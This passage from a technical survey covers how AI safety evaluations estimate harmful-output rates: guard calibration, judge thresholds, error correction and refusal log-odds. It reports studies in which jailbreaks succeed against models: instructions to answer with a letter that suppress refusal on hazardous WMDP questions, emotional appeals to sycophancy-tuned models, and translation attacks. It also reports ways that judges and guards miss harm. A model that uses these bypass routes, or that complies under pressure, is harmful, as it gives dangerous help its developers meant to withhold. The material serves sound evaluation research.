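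Liu and colleagues fitted the temperature T on one benchmark, XSTest, and applied it to the others. This barely changed WildGuard's average ECE for prompts, from 14.4% to 14.0%. For answers, it lowered Llama-Guard's average from 22.7% to 19.4% but raised MD-Judge's from 11.4% to 14.5%, perhaps because MD-Judge wasn't already overconfident. Fitting T on labelled examples from the target data helped more. On WildGuardMix prompts, Llama-Guard's ECE fell from 28.6% to 26.0% with the XSTest temperature, and to 19.9% with one fitted on 100 examples from WildGuardMix's training data.

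Contextual calibration needs no labels. The researcher gives the guard an input with no content, such as a single space, and records its probabilities for the two verdicts. The researcher then divides the guard's probabilities for each real input by these and renormalises, which amounts to subtracting a constant from d. This may change verdicts, but it too preserves the order of the outputs. It lowered the average ECE for prompts by 0.2 to 2.9 points for five of the six guards.

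The exception was WildGuard, whose average ECE rose from 14.4% to 24.1%. WildGuard rates a single space as 99.5% likely to be safe, so the correction multiplies the odds of harm by 199 for every prompt, and a prompt that scored 0.005 ends up at 0.5. On SimpleSafetyTests, where every prompt is harmful, the ECE fell from 4.4% to 0.2%. On OpenAI's benchmark, where most prompts are safe, it rose from 33.8% to 58.7%. The method also did badly for several guards when they classified answers, and raised MD-Judge's average ECE to 33.3%.

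Liu and colleagues also tried batch calibration, which divides the guard's probabilities by their average over a batch of unlabelled inputs. This is a bad choice for estimating failure rates, because if most outputs in a batch are harmful, the average probability of harm should be high, and the correction removes what the evaluator wants to measure. On SimpleSafetyTests, batch calibration raised WildGuard's ECE from 4.4% to 25.2%. None of the three methods brought any guard's average ECE below 10%, for prompts or answers.

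### Later comparisons of guards and general models

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared six general language models and four guard models on the same items, about 200 from each of seven benchmarks. Half of the items were harmful. The general models chose between two options, "flag" and "do not flag", and Hu computed their confidence from the logits of the option letters.

Of the five models Hu ranked, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE, at 12.7%, but missed 54% of the harmful items, more than any other. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest ECE, at 36.8%, and missed only 8% of the harmful items, but it flagged 85% of the harmless ones. Someone choosing between the two by ECE would pick OLMo, which missed about seven times as many harmful items. When Hu calculated ECE separately for each type of item, OLMo's was 31.0% on harmful items and 6.3% on harmless ones, while Llama's was 3.0% and 73.0%.

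Pooling the benchmarks also made OLMo look better calibrated than it was on some of them, because errors in opposite directions cancelled, as they did for Jev. On BeaverTails, a set of prompts with answers, OLMo missed 94% of harmful items and had an ECE of 44.6%, compared with 3.9% on the Aegis benchmark.

Temperature scaling worked much better in Hu's tests than in Liu and colleagues'. Hu fitted one temperature per general model, between 2.7 and 9.0, and cut the ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6. Much of this success probably came from fitting on a random half of the same pooled items, whereas Liu and colleagues had to apply their temperature to other benchmarks. OLMo's ECE fell from 12.5% to 4.8% on the held-out half, but the model still missed 54% of harmful items. Its confidence ranking was also poor, with errors in 24.7% of the more confident half of its verdicts, compared with 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B.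 Temperature scaling cannot change these error rates.

Better calibration can come with worse ranking. When Hu asked the general models to state their confidence on a scale from 1 to 10, the stated confidence was better calibrated than confidence derived from the logits for all six models, but worse at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. The results also depended on the layout of the question. On a benchmark of moral judgements, swapping the letters of the two options reduced the share of harmful items OLMo missed from 80% to 2%, but raised the share of harmless items it flagged from 3% to 73%.

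The guards were better calibrated on average than the general models and raised fewer false alarms, but two of them missed far more harm. The table gives Hu's figures for the six benchmarks that suit the guards' policies.

| Model | ECE | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General models (mean) | 20.5% | 32.9% | 18.2% |
| Aegis 7B | 7.6% | 18.7% | 16.7% |
| WildGuard 7B | 9.2% | 13.1% | 10.9% |
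| Llama Guard 3 8B | 15.5% | 4.8% | 34.5% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 17.8% | 3.8% | 50.2% |

WildGuard and Aegis were each trained on data that overlaps with one benchmark, so their results may look better than they should. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, and it missed most of the harmful items in BeaverTails. Half of the items were harmful, but ShieldGemma flagged only about 27% of them and Llama Guard 3 about 35%, so neither share would have been a valid upper bound on the failure rate.

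*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest comparison of newer guards, including the team's own, LLaDA-Guard. LLaDA-Guard hides parts of a text, measures how well it can reconstruct them under the label "safe" and under the label "unsafe", and compares the two. Its average ECE over seven benchmarks was 8.8%, the lowest of the thirteen models tested. Llama Guard 3 had 9.5%, WildGuard 10.9%, Llama Guard 4 12.7% and the largest Qwen3Guard 13.8%. Qwen3Guard was the best at ranking harmful items above harmless ones, so here too the model that ranked best was not the best calibrated.

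Lek and colleagues also report the negative log-likelihood, which is the average of −ln(probability given to the true label). A wrong verdict with 90% confidence scores 2.3, and one with 99.9% confidence scores 6.9, so a few very confident errors can dominate the average. Llama Guard 4 scored 1.69 and Qwen3Guard 0.48, although their ECEs differ by only about a point. Llama Guard 4 must therefore have made some errors with extreme confidence, which hardly affect the ECE. The average can't be used to tell whether these errors were missed harm or false alarms.

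The prompt also affects how the newer guards classify the answer. Lek and colleagues paired the same 250 safe answers first with safe prompts and then with unsafe ones. The share of answers classified as unsafe rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 6 for LLaDA-Guard. It hardly changed for ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which use separate instructions for prompts and answers.

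A difference of one or two points in ECE between guards probably means little, because the ECE also depends on how researchers run the test. On ToxicChat, a benchmark of real users' prompts, WildGuard's ECE was 19.8% in Liu and colleagues' study and 8.0% in Lek and colleagues'. The ECE also depends on the reference used. *ProbGuard* (2026) trains a guard to estimate risk from the first few words of an answer, and measures its ECE against a target constructed from the tested model's output probabilities. A low ECE there shows that the guard agrees with that target, but not necessarily with human labels.

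### Calibration at the lowest scores

A bound on rare failures depends on outputs that the guard scores close to zero, and ECE measures very little about how well calibrated those scores are. Liu and colleagues used 15 bins, so all "safe" verdicts with P(unsafe) below 6.7% fall into the same one. Suppose 10,000 outputs land there, half scored 0.01% and half scored 1%, for an average of about 0.5%. If 50 of them are harmful, the frequency of harm is also 0.5%, and the bin adds almost nothing to the ECE. But all 50 could be among the outputs scored 0.01%, in which case 1% of those outputs are harmful, a hundred times their score.

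Calibration also depends on the share of harmful items in the data. Half of the items in *Safety-Flag* are harmful, and a temperature fitted to them suits data with that share. If the share fell to 1% and the harmful and harmless items otherwise stayed the same, the odds of harm at every score would be 99 times lower. A score of 0.5 would then correspond to a probability of about 1%, and a score of 0.02 to about 0.02%. Uncorrected scores would overstate the probability of harm, which only makes an upper bound looser. The error becomes dangerous if the harmful outputs also change, for example towards a kind of harm that the guard's policy doesn't cover.

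Finer bins wouldn't solve the problem, because the benchmarks are too small. The largest set that Liu and colleagues used, from ToxicChat, has 2,853 prompts. Even if a guard had scored all of them near zero and none had been harmful, there would be too few to support a harm rate below 0.1%, which takes 2,995 harmless prompts.

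## Judge ratings and the choice of a threshold

Unlike a guard model's probability, a judge's rating of 4 out of 5 can't be compared directly with the frequency of harm, so an evaluator who wants a failure rate has to decide which ratings count as failures. The meaning of a high rating varies a lot between scales.

### How the scales are built

One widely used scale comes from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of 313 forbidden requests. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, designed it because many jailbreak papers counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as a success, even if it was useless. A general language model reads the request and the answer, and records whether the answer is a refusal (r = 1) or not (r = 0). It then rates from 1 to 5 how specific (s) and how convincing (c) the answer is. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is their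 average, or zero for a refusal:

score = (1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8.

An answer with s = 4 and c = 5 scores 0.875. An answer that doesn't refuse but gets the lowest rating on both s and c scores 0, like a refusal.

The score can take only nine values, and one of them, 0.5, is a common threshold. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, count scores above 0.5 as successful attacks. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) counts any score above 0 as a failure and uses 0.5 or more as a stricter standard. An answer rated 3 on both scales scores exactly 0.5, so it is a failure under both of the second paper's standards but not a successful attack under the first paper's.

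Souly and colleagues compared their StrongREJECT scores with human ratings of 1,361 answers. Five people rated each answer from 1 to 5, and the median rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, served as the reference. StrongREJECT's scores were on average 0.012 too high. Scores from GPT-4 Judge, an earlier 1-to-5 rubric, were 0.208 too high, and those from keyword matching, which counts every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, were 0.484 too high.

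Most of StrongREJECT's advantage over GPT-4 Judge came from harmless answers. On answers that people had scored above zero, its average absolute error was 0.196, compared with 0.212 for GPT-4 Judge, a difference within the margin of error. An average over all answers can be misleading, as with OpenAI's moderation tool. Its average error over all answers was 0.197, lower than GPT-4 Judge's 0.262, but on the answers that people had scored above zero it was 0.761. Those higher-scored answers can have made up at most about a quarter of the total (0.197 / 0.761), so a tool that rated almost everything harmless still did fairly well overall.

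Most judges output a single rating. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Video-SafetyBench*, use more of the judge's information. They test models that answer questions about videos, and they prompt Qwen2.5-72B to rate each answer's toxicity from 1 to 5. Instead of keeping the rating it outputs, they take its logits for the five possible ratings, convert them to probabilities p(1) to p(5) that add up to 1, and compute the expected rating:

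RJScore = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + 3 × p(3) + 4 × p(4) + 5 × p(5).

Suppose the judge's probabilities for ratings 1 to 5 are 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10% for one answer, and 30%, 20%, 40%, 8% and 2% for another. The most likely rating is 3 for both, but their RJScores are 3.0 and 2.32. The formula treats all steps on the scale as equal. It also loses information about how spread out the probabilities are, since a judge that gives 50% each to ratings 1 and 5 would also produce an RJScore of 3.0.

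To choose a threshold, Liu, Li and colleagues collected human labels for 1,132 answers from four models, taking the majority vote of at least three people for each answer. They divided the answers into five parts. For each part, they found the threshold that agreed best with the labels on the other four, then tested it on that part. The best threshold was 2.85 every time, and agreement averaged 91.0%.

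The same model agreed with people on 88.4% of answers when it gave a plain verdict. RJScore did better because it flagged only 12.3% of harmless answers, compared with 18.4% for the plain verdict. It missed slightly more harmful answers, 5.8% compared with 4.7%, but this difference is small relative to the variation between the five parts.

### When higher ratings don't mean more harm

A threshold on a rating is most useful if the rating is monotone in harm. HarmMetric Eval tests this by giving judges harmful and harmless answers to the same requests. The harmless answers include replies to a different question, repetitions of the request, and promises such as "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide" with nothing after them.

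One of the judges was GPT-4o with a 1-to-5 rubric that Yang and colleagues call Fine-tuning Eval. It gave answers that repeated the request an average of 4.661. Each request also had three irrelevant answers, and the highest-rated of the three averaged 4.410. A group of harmful answers, which began with a refusal and then complied after a jailbreak, averaged 4.014. The comparison between irrelevant and harmful answers is somewhat unfair, because taking the highest of three ratings raises the average for irrelevant answers, which doesn't happen with the repetitions. The 4.014 average also covers only one group of harmful answers.

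Yang and colleagues attribute these ratings to the rubric, which is vague about relevance and usefulness for every level below 5. When they gave GPT-4o StrongREJECT's instructions, under which irrelevant or unspecific answers count as refusals, it rated irrelevant answers 0.220 on average and repetitions 0.015, on a scale from 0 to 1. But the judge from JailbreakBench, another benchmark, gave empty promises an average of 0.961 out of 1 despite instructions to classify them as safe.

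For an upper bound, harmful answers with low ratings are a bigger problem than useless answers with high ones. An average of 4.014 on a scale that ends at 5 means that at least about a quarter of those answers were rated below 5, and an evaluator who counts only 5s as failures would miss them. Labelling a sample of outputs rated between 4 and 5 wouldn't reliably reveal the problem either, because most outputs in that range could be harmless repetitions.

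HarmMetric Eval can't show how often this happens in practice, since Yang and colleagues chose how many answers of each kind to include. But repetitions are common after some attacks. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data. For one model, 31 of the 50 answers they reviewed just translated the request back into English. Across three models, the attack's success rate was 96.0% by keyword matching, the highest of eight attacks, but 2.7% by a Qwen3 judge using StrongREJECT's criteria, the lowest of the eight.

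### One set of outputs, four failure rates

Judges can disagree almost as widely about ordinary harmful answers. Gao (2026) compared four judges in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, using 596 outputs that three people had labelled by majority vote. One judge was the classifier from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, and was trained for this task. The others were small general-purpose models that Gao prompted for a yes-or-no verdict.

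Gao reports precision, recall and accuracy, which together imply that 270 of the outputs were harmful and 326 harmless. The other two columns of the table follow from these counts.

| Judge | Outputs flagged | Precision | Recall | Unflagged outputs that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 52.9% | 0.835 | 0.974 | 2.5% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 36.2% | 0.810 | 0.648 | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.4% | 0.940 | 0.174 | 40.8% |
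| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.0% | 0.889 | 0.059 | 43.9% |

The true share of harmful outputs was 45.3%. The classifier's flagged share is a valid upper bound on it, but the other three flagged shares are too low. Qwen2.5-3B's is too low by a factor of 15, despite a precision of 0.889. Gao also found that harmless framing around an unchanged harmful text could reverse a judge's verdict.

The comparison probably favours the classifier, since HarmBench's developers built this dataset to validate it. Gao also didn't tune the prompts for the general models and notes that the prompts' wording may explain some of the low recall.

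*Detecting Is Not Resolving* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) used two of the same models as judges and found errors in the opposite direction. The study examined models that answer questions from retrieved documents, some of them misleading. The judges rated answers from 0 (safe) to 3 (severe), and the study counted ratings of 2 or more as dangerous. Of 194 answers that people had also labelled, Qwen2.5-3B rated 41% dangerous, Qwen2.5-7B 55% and a 14B judge 32%, while people judged 15% dangerous.

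The judges often flagged answers that discussed a risk without recommending anything dangerous. Their false-positive rates were 38%, 50% and 24%, whereas Gao's figures imply less than 1% for the same 3B and 7B models. The prompts and material differed, so an evaluator can't assume that an error rate measured for Qwen2.5-3B in one setting will hold in another.

Yu and colleagues describe their automated danger rates as upper bounds. That holds on the labelled sample, but only because the judges raised so many false alarms. False alarms account for about 32 of the 41 points in the 3B judge's reported rate, so it must have missed around four in ten of the dangerous answers. The judges' rankings of the tested models also agreed poorly with the human ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.26 for both smaller judges. Even a comparison between models, which doesn't need an accurate rate, would therefore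 have been unreliable.

### Correcting for known errors

If an evaluator knows a judge's recall and its specificity (the share of harmless outputs that it passes), simple algebra recovers the failure rate. With r for the failure rate, the judge flags

reported rate = recall × r + (1 − specificity) × (1 − r).

Solving for r gives

r = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1).

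Epidemiologists developed this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Lee and colleagues apply it to language-model judges, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the estimator's sampling distribution.

In Gao's data, the HarmBench classifier passed 274 of 326 harmless outputs, a specificity of about 0.84. Its reported rate of 52.9% then becomes

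(0.529 + 0.840 − 1) / (0.974 + 0.840 − 1) = 0.453,

which is the true rate, as it must be for the data that supplied the error rates.

Now suppose that the same classifier reports an attack success rate of 10% for a new system. The formula gives (0.10 + 0.84 − 1) / 0.814, or about −7%, which is impossible for a failure rate. The result is negative because, with these error rates, the classifier would flag about 16% of outputs even if none were harmful. A reported rate of 10% is therefore compatible with no harmful outputs. In a large sample, however, a rate this far below 16% would suggest that the classifier raises fewer false alarms on the new system than it did in Gao's data.

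In *Video-SafetyBench*, RJScore flagged 12.3% of harmless answers in the labelled sample. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose answers weren't in that sample, had an attack success rate of only 7.8% by RJScore on openly harmful questions. With 1,132 questions, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, so at least one of RJScore's error rates must have been different for Claude.

Gao suggests a simpler correction, which is to multiply the reported rate by the judge's precision. For a report of 10%, this gives 8.35%. In Gao's data it works fairly well, turning 52.9% into 44.1%, because it removes the false alarms and the classifier misses little. But precision drops when harm becomes rarer, as in the first section's example:

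precision = recall × r / (recall × r + (1 − specificity) × (1 − r)).

If the classifier's recall and specificity stay fixed, its precision falls from 83.5% when 45.3% of outputs are harmful to about 40% when 10% are, and to about 6% when 1% are. At the 1% rate, the classifier would flag 16.8% of outputs. Gao's correction, which multiplies that share by 83.5%, would give 14%, fourteen times the true rate. That error is on the cautious side, but if 90% of outputs were harmful, the correction would give about 75%, which is too low. Gao also points out that multiplying by precision doesn't help with judges whose main fault is low recall.

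The Rogan–Gladen formula accounts for a new base rate, but not for a change in recall or specificity. The HarmBench classifier missed 2.6% of harmful outputs in Gao's data but 43.0% in *Video-SafetyBench*. Its false-positive rate in *Video-SafetyBench* was 2.7%, and about half of the labelled answers were harmful, so it must have flagged about 30% of the labelled answers. Applying the formula with Gao's error rates would give an estimated harm rate of about 17%, a third of the true rate.

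Small errors in the inputs also grow when the denominator, recall + specificity − 1, is small. For Qwen2.5-3B in Gao's data, it is only 0.053, so an error of one percentage point in the reported rate moves the corrected rate by 19 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that using one set of error rates for several models can greatly amplify bias for the same reason. Even for the HarmBench classifier, 326 harmless outputs are only enough to estimate the specificity to within about 4 points at 95% confidence. When the failure rate is near zero, this alone makes the corrected rate uncertain by about 5 points.

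A judge's false positive rate also depends on whether evaluators count answers or requests. Evaluators often sample several answers to each request and keep the one with the highest rating. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one answer for 63% of requests that received 100 harmless answers. Nguyen and colleagues asked Llama 2 each of 50 unmodified requests 100 times. Keyword matching counted all 50 requests as successes, the judge with StrongREJECT's criteria counted half, and an informal check by hand found about 42%. They recommend validating the whole procedure, including the selection of answers, and note that StrongREJECT's own validation doesn't automatically apply when someone uses a different judge model, as they did.

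### Agreement or a low miss rate

The threshold of 2.85 for RJScore maximises agreement with human labels. This measure gives missed harmful outputs and false alarms equal weight. If the link function is monotone, agreement is highest when the evaluator flags exactly the outputs that are more likely than not to be harmful, so g(τ) is about 50%. Outputs just below such a threshold are harmful nearly half the time. An evaluator who needs a small m(τ) usually has to set the threshold lower.

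The table shows invented results for 1,000 outputs that a judge rated from 1 to 5.

| Rating | Outputs | Harmful | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 2 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 120 | 6 | 5% |
| 3 | 80 | 24 | 30% |
| 4 | 60 | 42 | 70% |
| 5 | 40 | 36 | 90% |

Counting ratings of 4 and 5 as failures gives the best agreement, 94.6%. It leaves 32 harmful outputs among the 900 below the threshold, so m(τ) is 3.6%. This threshold flags 10% of outputs, although 11% are harmful. If the evaluator also counts ratings of 3, agreement drops to 91.4%, but m(τ) falls to about 1%.

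The lower threshold is better when the evaluator wants to reuse the result for a safer version of the model. Suppose the next version gets a rating of 1 for 98% of its outputs, 2 for 1.5% and 3 for the remaining 0.5%, and that the link is stable. About 0.5% of its outputs are then harmful. The agreement threshold flags nothing, but the two-term bound from the earlier section is still 3.6%, all from m(τ). The lower threshold gives a bound of 0.5% + 1.0% = 1.5%. Counting ratings of 2 as failures too would reduce m(τ) to 0.3% but raise the flagged share to 2%, for a bound of 2.3%. The best threshold for a bound therefore depends on the scores the evaluator expects from later systems.

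The threshold with the best agreement also changes when harm becomes rarer. If the table had a tenth as many harmful outputs and the same number of harmless ones, harmful outputs would be in the minority even at a rating of 5 (3.6 against 4). Flagging nothing would then give the best agreement. Some researchers instead report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce and is zero for a judge that flags nothing. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* found high raw agreement but a lower kappa between two judges when harmful outputs were extremely rare. Like raw agreement, kappa combines misses and false alarms, so an evaluator who needs a bound still has to measure misses separately.

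In *Video-SafetyBench*, keyword matching had the fewest misses but was one of the worst methods by agreement with people. It agreed with them on 76.5% of answers because it flagged 46.4% of the harmless ones, but it missed 0.7% of the harmful ones. About half of the answers were harmful, which puts m(τ) at about 1.3% for keyword matching and 6.2% for RJScore at its best threshold. Keyword matching would do much worse on models that begin with a refusal and then comply, so its low miss rate may not carry over to other data.

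### Whose label counts

Recall, specificity and m(τ) are all calculated as if the human label were correct, but people often disagree about borderline cases. For *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people in the United States to rate the same 150 prompts from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (maximum harm). The participants rated requests, not model outputs. Li and colleagues deliberately chose mostly borderline prompts, so the study overstates how often people would disagree about ordinary material. Disagreement was greatest for prompts of middling to fairly high harmfulness, and evaluators tend to put thresholds in that same range.

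Some of the disagreement was systematic. People who had experienced more toxicity online or used social media more often gave higher ratings, while men and people who were more educated or more liberal gave lower ones. These and other rater traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when combinations of traits were included, compared with 27% for features of the prompts. A panel with the right demographic mix would therefore leave most of the disagreement in place.

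Individual judgements were easier to predict from the person's other ratings than from averages over all raters. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the ratings for 100 prompts and had it predict how individual people would rate the other 50. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average error was 0.196 with the person's own ratings as examples and 0.254 with the averages. WildGuard's probabilities had an average error of 0.364, not much better than the 0.386 for random guesses, and its yes-or-no verdicts did worse than guessing, at 0.403.

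Gao's reference labels came from panels of three, and *Video-SafetyBench* used at least three people per answer. If 60% of all potential annotators would call an output harmful, a randomly chosen panel of three will label it harmless by majority vote 35% of the time. Some of a judge's apparent errors on such outputs are therefore due to the choice of panel, and the judge's measured recall would be different with a different panel.

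The rule for combining votes matters even more for m(τ). If one person in five would call an output harmful, a majority of three people would label it harmful about 10% of the time, and at least one of the three would do so 49% of the time. If such outputs made up 1% of everything below the threshold, they would add 0.1 percentage points to m(τ) under majority vote and 0.5 points under a rule that counts any harmful vote. Even under majority vote, these outputs alone would use up the entire 0.1% allowed for missed harm in the earlier example.

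## Refusal log-odds as a measure of harmful compliance

A model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Refusal log-odds require only the model's probabilities for the first token, whereas a judge can rate an answer only after the model has written it. For each model, Arditi and colleagues choose a small set of tokens that usually open its refusals. For a model whose refusals begin "I cannot" or "I'm sorry", the set might contain only "I". The sum of these tokens' probabilities is the r in the log-odds.

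An evaluator who uses refusal log-odds to measure harm assumes that replies opening with a refusal phrase go on to refuse, and that refusals contain nothing harmful. Both assumptions fail for some models and prompts.

### What log-odds of 5 mean

If the refusal log-odds for a prompt are 5, then

r = 1 / (1 + e^(−5)) = 0.9933,

so 99.33% of replies open with a refusal token. In 10,000 samples, about 67 would open some other way. The metric doesn't show how many of these 67 are harmful. Some may be refusals in unusual words, some may be harmless answers, and some may give dangerous help. An evaluator could instead compute the log-probability of a particular harmful answer, but that would cover only one wording.

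The two-term bound on the failure rate still applies if replies with other openings take the place of flagged outputs:

P(Y = 1) ≤ (1 − r) + m,

where m is the share of replies with a refusal opening that are harmful all the same. With a guard model or a judge, the evaluator has to estimate the flagged share from a sample. Here the model's own probabilities give 1 − r exactly for each prompt. They give no information about m, which still requires labels. If m is 1%, the bound is 1.67% at log-odds of 5, and doubling the log-odds to 10 only lowers it to just over 1%.

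The figure of 67 also assumes that the model samples from its unmodified probabilities, which many models don't do by default. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, list the default settings for Qwen2.5-7B, which keep only the most likely tokens that together reach 80% of the probability. With these settings, if "I" alone has 99.33%, all 10,000 replies open with "I". A high sampling temperature has the opposite effect, and a temperature of 2 halves the log-odds between any two tokens. If "I" is the only refusal token, at least 759 replies in 10,000 would then open some other way, and more if several tokens share the remaining probability.

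### Whether the first token predicts a refusal

Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, measured how well an answer's first token identifies a refusal. They removed the answer options from WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and sampled several answers to each question from two models. For Llama-3.1-8B, 99.5% of 3,713 refusals began with "I", compared with 1.7% of 32,967 other answers. For Qwen3-8B, 94.4% of 375 refusals began with "I" or "As", compared with 0.8% of 28,969 other answers.

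The counts imply that about 13% of Llama's answers with a refusal opening, and about 40% of Qwen's, were not refusals. The shares are this large, even though these rates look excellent, because refusals were rare in this test. They would be much smaller on prompts that a model nearly always refuses, for the same reason that a classifier's precision rises when harm is common.

The figures probably also overstate how well the tokens indicate refusal. Epifantsev and colleagues identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", many of which begin with "I". Their method would count a reply that only calls the request illegal as an answer.

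Howard and colleagues identified refusals by majority vote among three guard models, a method that doesn't depend on particular phrases. They collected 8,512 refusals from seven open models that always output their most likely next token, and compared the openings with lists of typical refusal phrases, partly tailored to each model. The lists missed 715 refusals, or 8.4%. Of these, 263 opened by deflecting ("I'm here to provide factual information"), 188 by objecting to the request or its premise, and 181 by refusing in words that weren't on the list, such as "No, I cannot". The share missed ranged from 2.5% for Llama-3.1-8B to 20.3% for Qwen2.5-7B, so accuracy measured on one model may not hold for another.

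Checking only for the first token "I" would catch some refusals that the lists missed, such as "I'm here to provide factual information", but it would also match "I can help you with that". In Qwen2.5's usual refusal, "I'm sorry, but I can't", "sorry" is the third token and "can't" starts at the seventh. The first token therefore doesn't show whether the model will refuse.

In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) use log p("I can't"), the log-probability that a reply from Llama-3.2-3B opens with those words. They fitted a linear model to predict this value from Llama's internal features, then looked for the cut-off that best separated the harmful prompts Llama refused from those it answered. The cut-off was about −28, or a probability of less than one in a trillion. It applies to the linear model's rough predictions, so it isn't a typical probability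 for a refused prompt. But Habibi and colleagues conclude that the log-probability is low even for prompts that Llama refuses. An evaluator therefore can't interpret p("I can't") as the chance of a refusal, and has to set the cut-off by checking complete answers.

Changes in wording can also look like changes in safety. Howard and colleagues sampled 10,190 answers from Qwen2.5 at each of several temperatures, using harmful prompts that the model refused when it always chose the most likely token. As the temperature rose from 1 to 2, the share of answers with a standard refusal opening fell from 72.5% to 47.3%, but the share of coherent answers that didn't refuse rose only from 4.3% to 6.2%. Most of the 25-point drop came from refusals that were worded differently. An evaluator who tracked the openings would therefore have greatly overestimated the loss of refusals, and an upper bound on harm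 based on them would have counted these reworded refusals as possible harm.

A few refusals open as if the model were complying. Howard and colleagues found 31 of these among the 8,512, with the refusal starting a median of 22 tokens into the reply. In 29, the model declined before giving any of the requested content, and in two it gave part of it first. These 31 prompts also provide a rare but unrepresentative estimate of how often non-refusals are harmful. At a temperature of 2, the models produced coherent non-refusals in 104 of 310 samples, and the guard models judged 31 of the 310 harmful, so at most about 30% of those non-refusals were harmful.

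### The same question in another format

The WMDP questions normally come with four options and an instruction to answer with a single letter. In this format, the two models in Epifantsev and colleagues' study almost never refused, even on questions they usually refused without the options. They also answered those questions correctly about as often as the ones they never refused.

The instruction to give a letter caused most of the change. For 154 questions that Llama usually refused in open form but answered correctly as multiple choice, the probability of opening with "I" was about 0.5 when the prompt contained the options but not the instruction. Adding the instruction lowered this probability to about 0.05, a fall in log-odds from 0 to −2.9, and raised the probability of the correct letter to about 0.75. Three different wordings of the instruction had similar effects, as did placing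 it in the system prompt or in the user's message.

The first token is the right one to measure here because the model answers with a letter, but log-odds from one format shouldn't be used as evidence about another. A model may have low refusal log-odds on a multiple-choice question and pick the right option, yet have high log-odds and refuse when asked to explain the same hazardous topic in conversation. The study covers only two fairly small models, and the evidence for Qwen comes from 40 questions that it had refused and answered correctly. Still, the effect on Llama is large enough that an evaluator should compute the log-odds on prompts formatted as they will be in use.

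### Refusal and harm inside the model

Even a perfect measure of refusal might not measure harm. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They examined each model's internal activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting marks that follow the request. At each position, they averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless requests that it accepted. They then compared the activations h for other requests with these two averages, using cosine similarity:

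s(h) = cos(h, average for refused harmful) − cos(h, average for accepted harmless).

A positive s means that a request resembles the refused harmful requests more closely than the accepted harmless ones. The informative cases are harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the end of the request, the accepted harmful requests mostly resembled the refused harmful ones, so the activations clustered by harmfulness. At the end of the prompt, they resembled the accepted harmless ones, so the activations clustered by whether the model would refuse. The refused harmless requests showed the reverse pattern. In Llama 2, the clustering by refusal appeared only in later layers.

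Evaluators read refusal log-odds at the end of the prompt, where the activations mainly reflect refusal. A harmful request that the model is about to answer can therefore have the same low log-odds as a request for a recipe. To know that the prompts are harmful, evaluators need another source, usually the design of the test set.

Zhao and colleagues also separated the two concepts experimentally. After each harmless request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and it normally answered "No". Shifting the activations in the direction associated with harmfulness tended to change the answer to "Yes", while shifting them in the direction associated with refusal tended to leave it as "No". In this experiment, "No" is both a typical refusal token and a statement that the request is harmless, so its probability alone isn't enough to determine which concept has changed.

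### Requests refused once and answered later

Zhao and colleagues' results concern the harmfulness of requests and don't show how often a model that refuses will still produce a harmful answer. Wang, Zou and Wu (2026) report counts for one such case in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*. They gave each model two versions of 296 harmful requests, in separate conversations. One version was plain, and the other ended with a short emotional appeal to comply. They counted an answer as harmful if it gave usable help, even if it also contained a warning or a refusal.

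The tested models were Qwen3.5 models that Wang and colleagues had fine-tuned on sycophantic answers, which flatter the user or endorse bad ideas. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with a method meant to limit how much sycophancy the model learns. Both versions of the largest model refused 235 of the plain requests. With the appeal added, the version with ordinary fine-tuning gave harmful answers to at least 54 of these, or 23%.

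The other method did better. Under pressure, the largest model trained this way gave harmful answers to 5 of the 254 requests it refused when asked plainly, the middle one to 11 of 227 and the smallest to 26 of 224. These rates don't apply to released models, which developers don't normally train to flatter. In the largest model before fine-tuning, the appeal raised the refusal rate from 88.9% to 91.9%. An evaluator can't assume that pressure always weakens refusal, or that a model that refuses a plain request will still refuse when someone rephrases it.

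A single reply can also contain both a refusal and harmful help, as in the HarmMetric Eval answers that begin with a refusal and then comply. Such replies count towards m in the bound. A request that the model refuses at first but answers after it is rephrased does not count towards m, because the log-odds may be correct for the original wording. To cover these cases, the evaluator has to include the rephrased requests in the distribution that defines the failure rate.

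### Partial answers and reasoning

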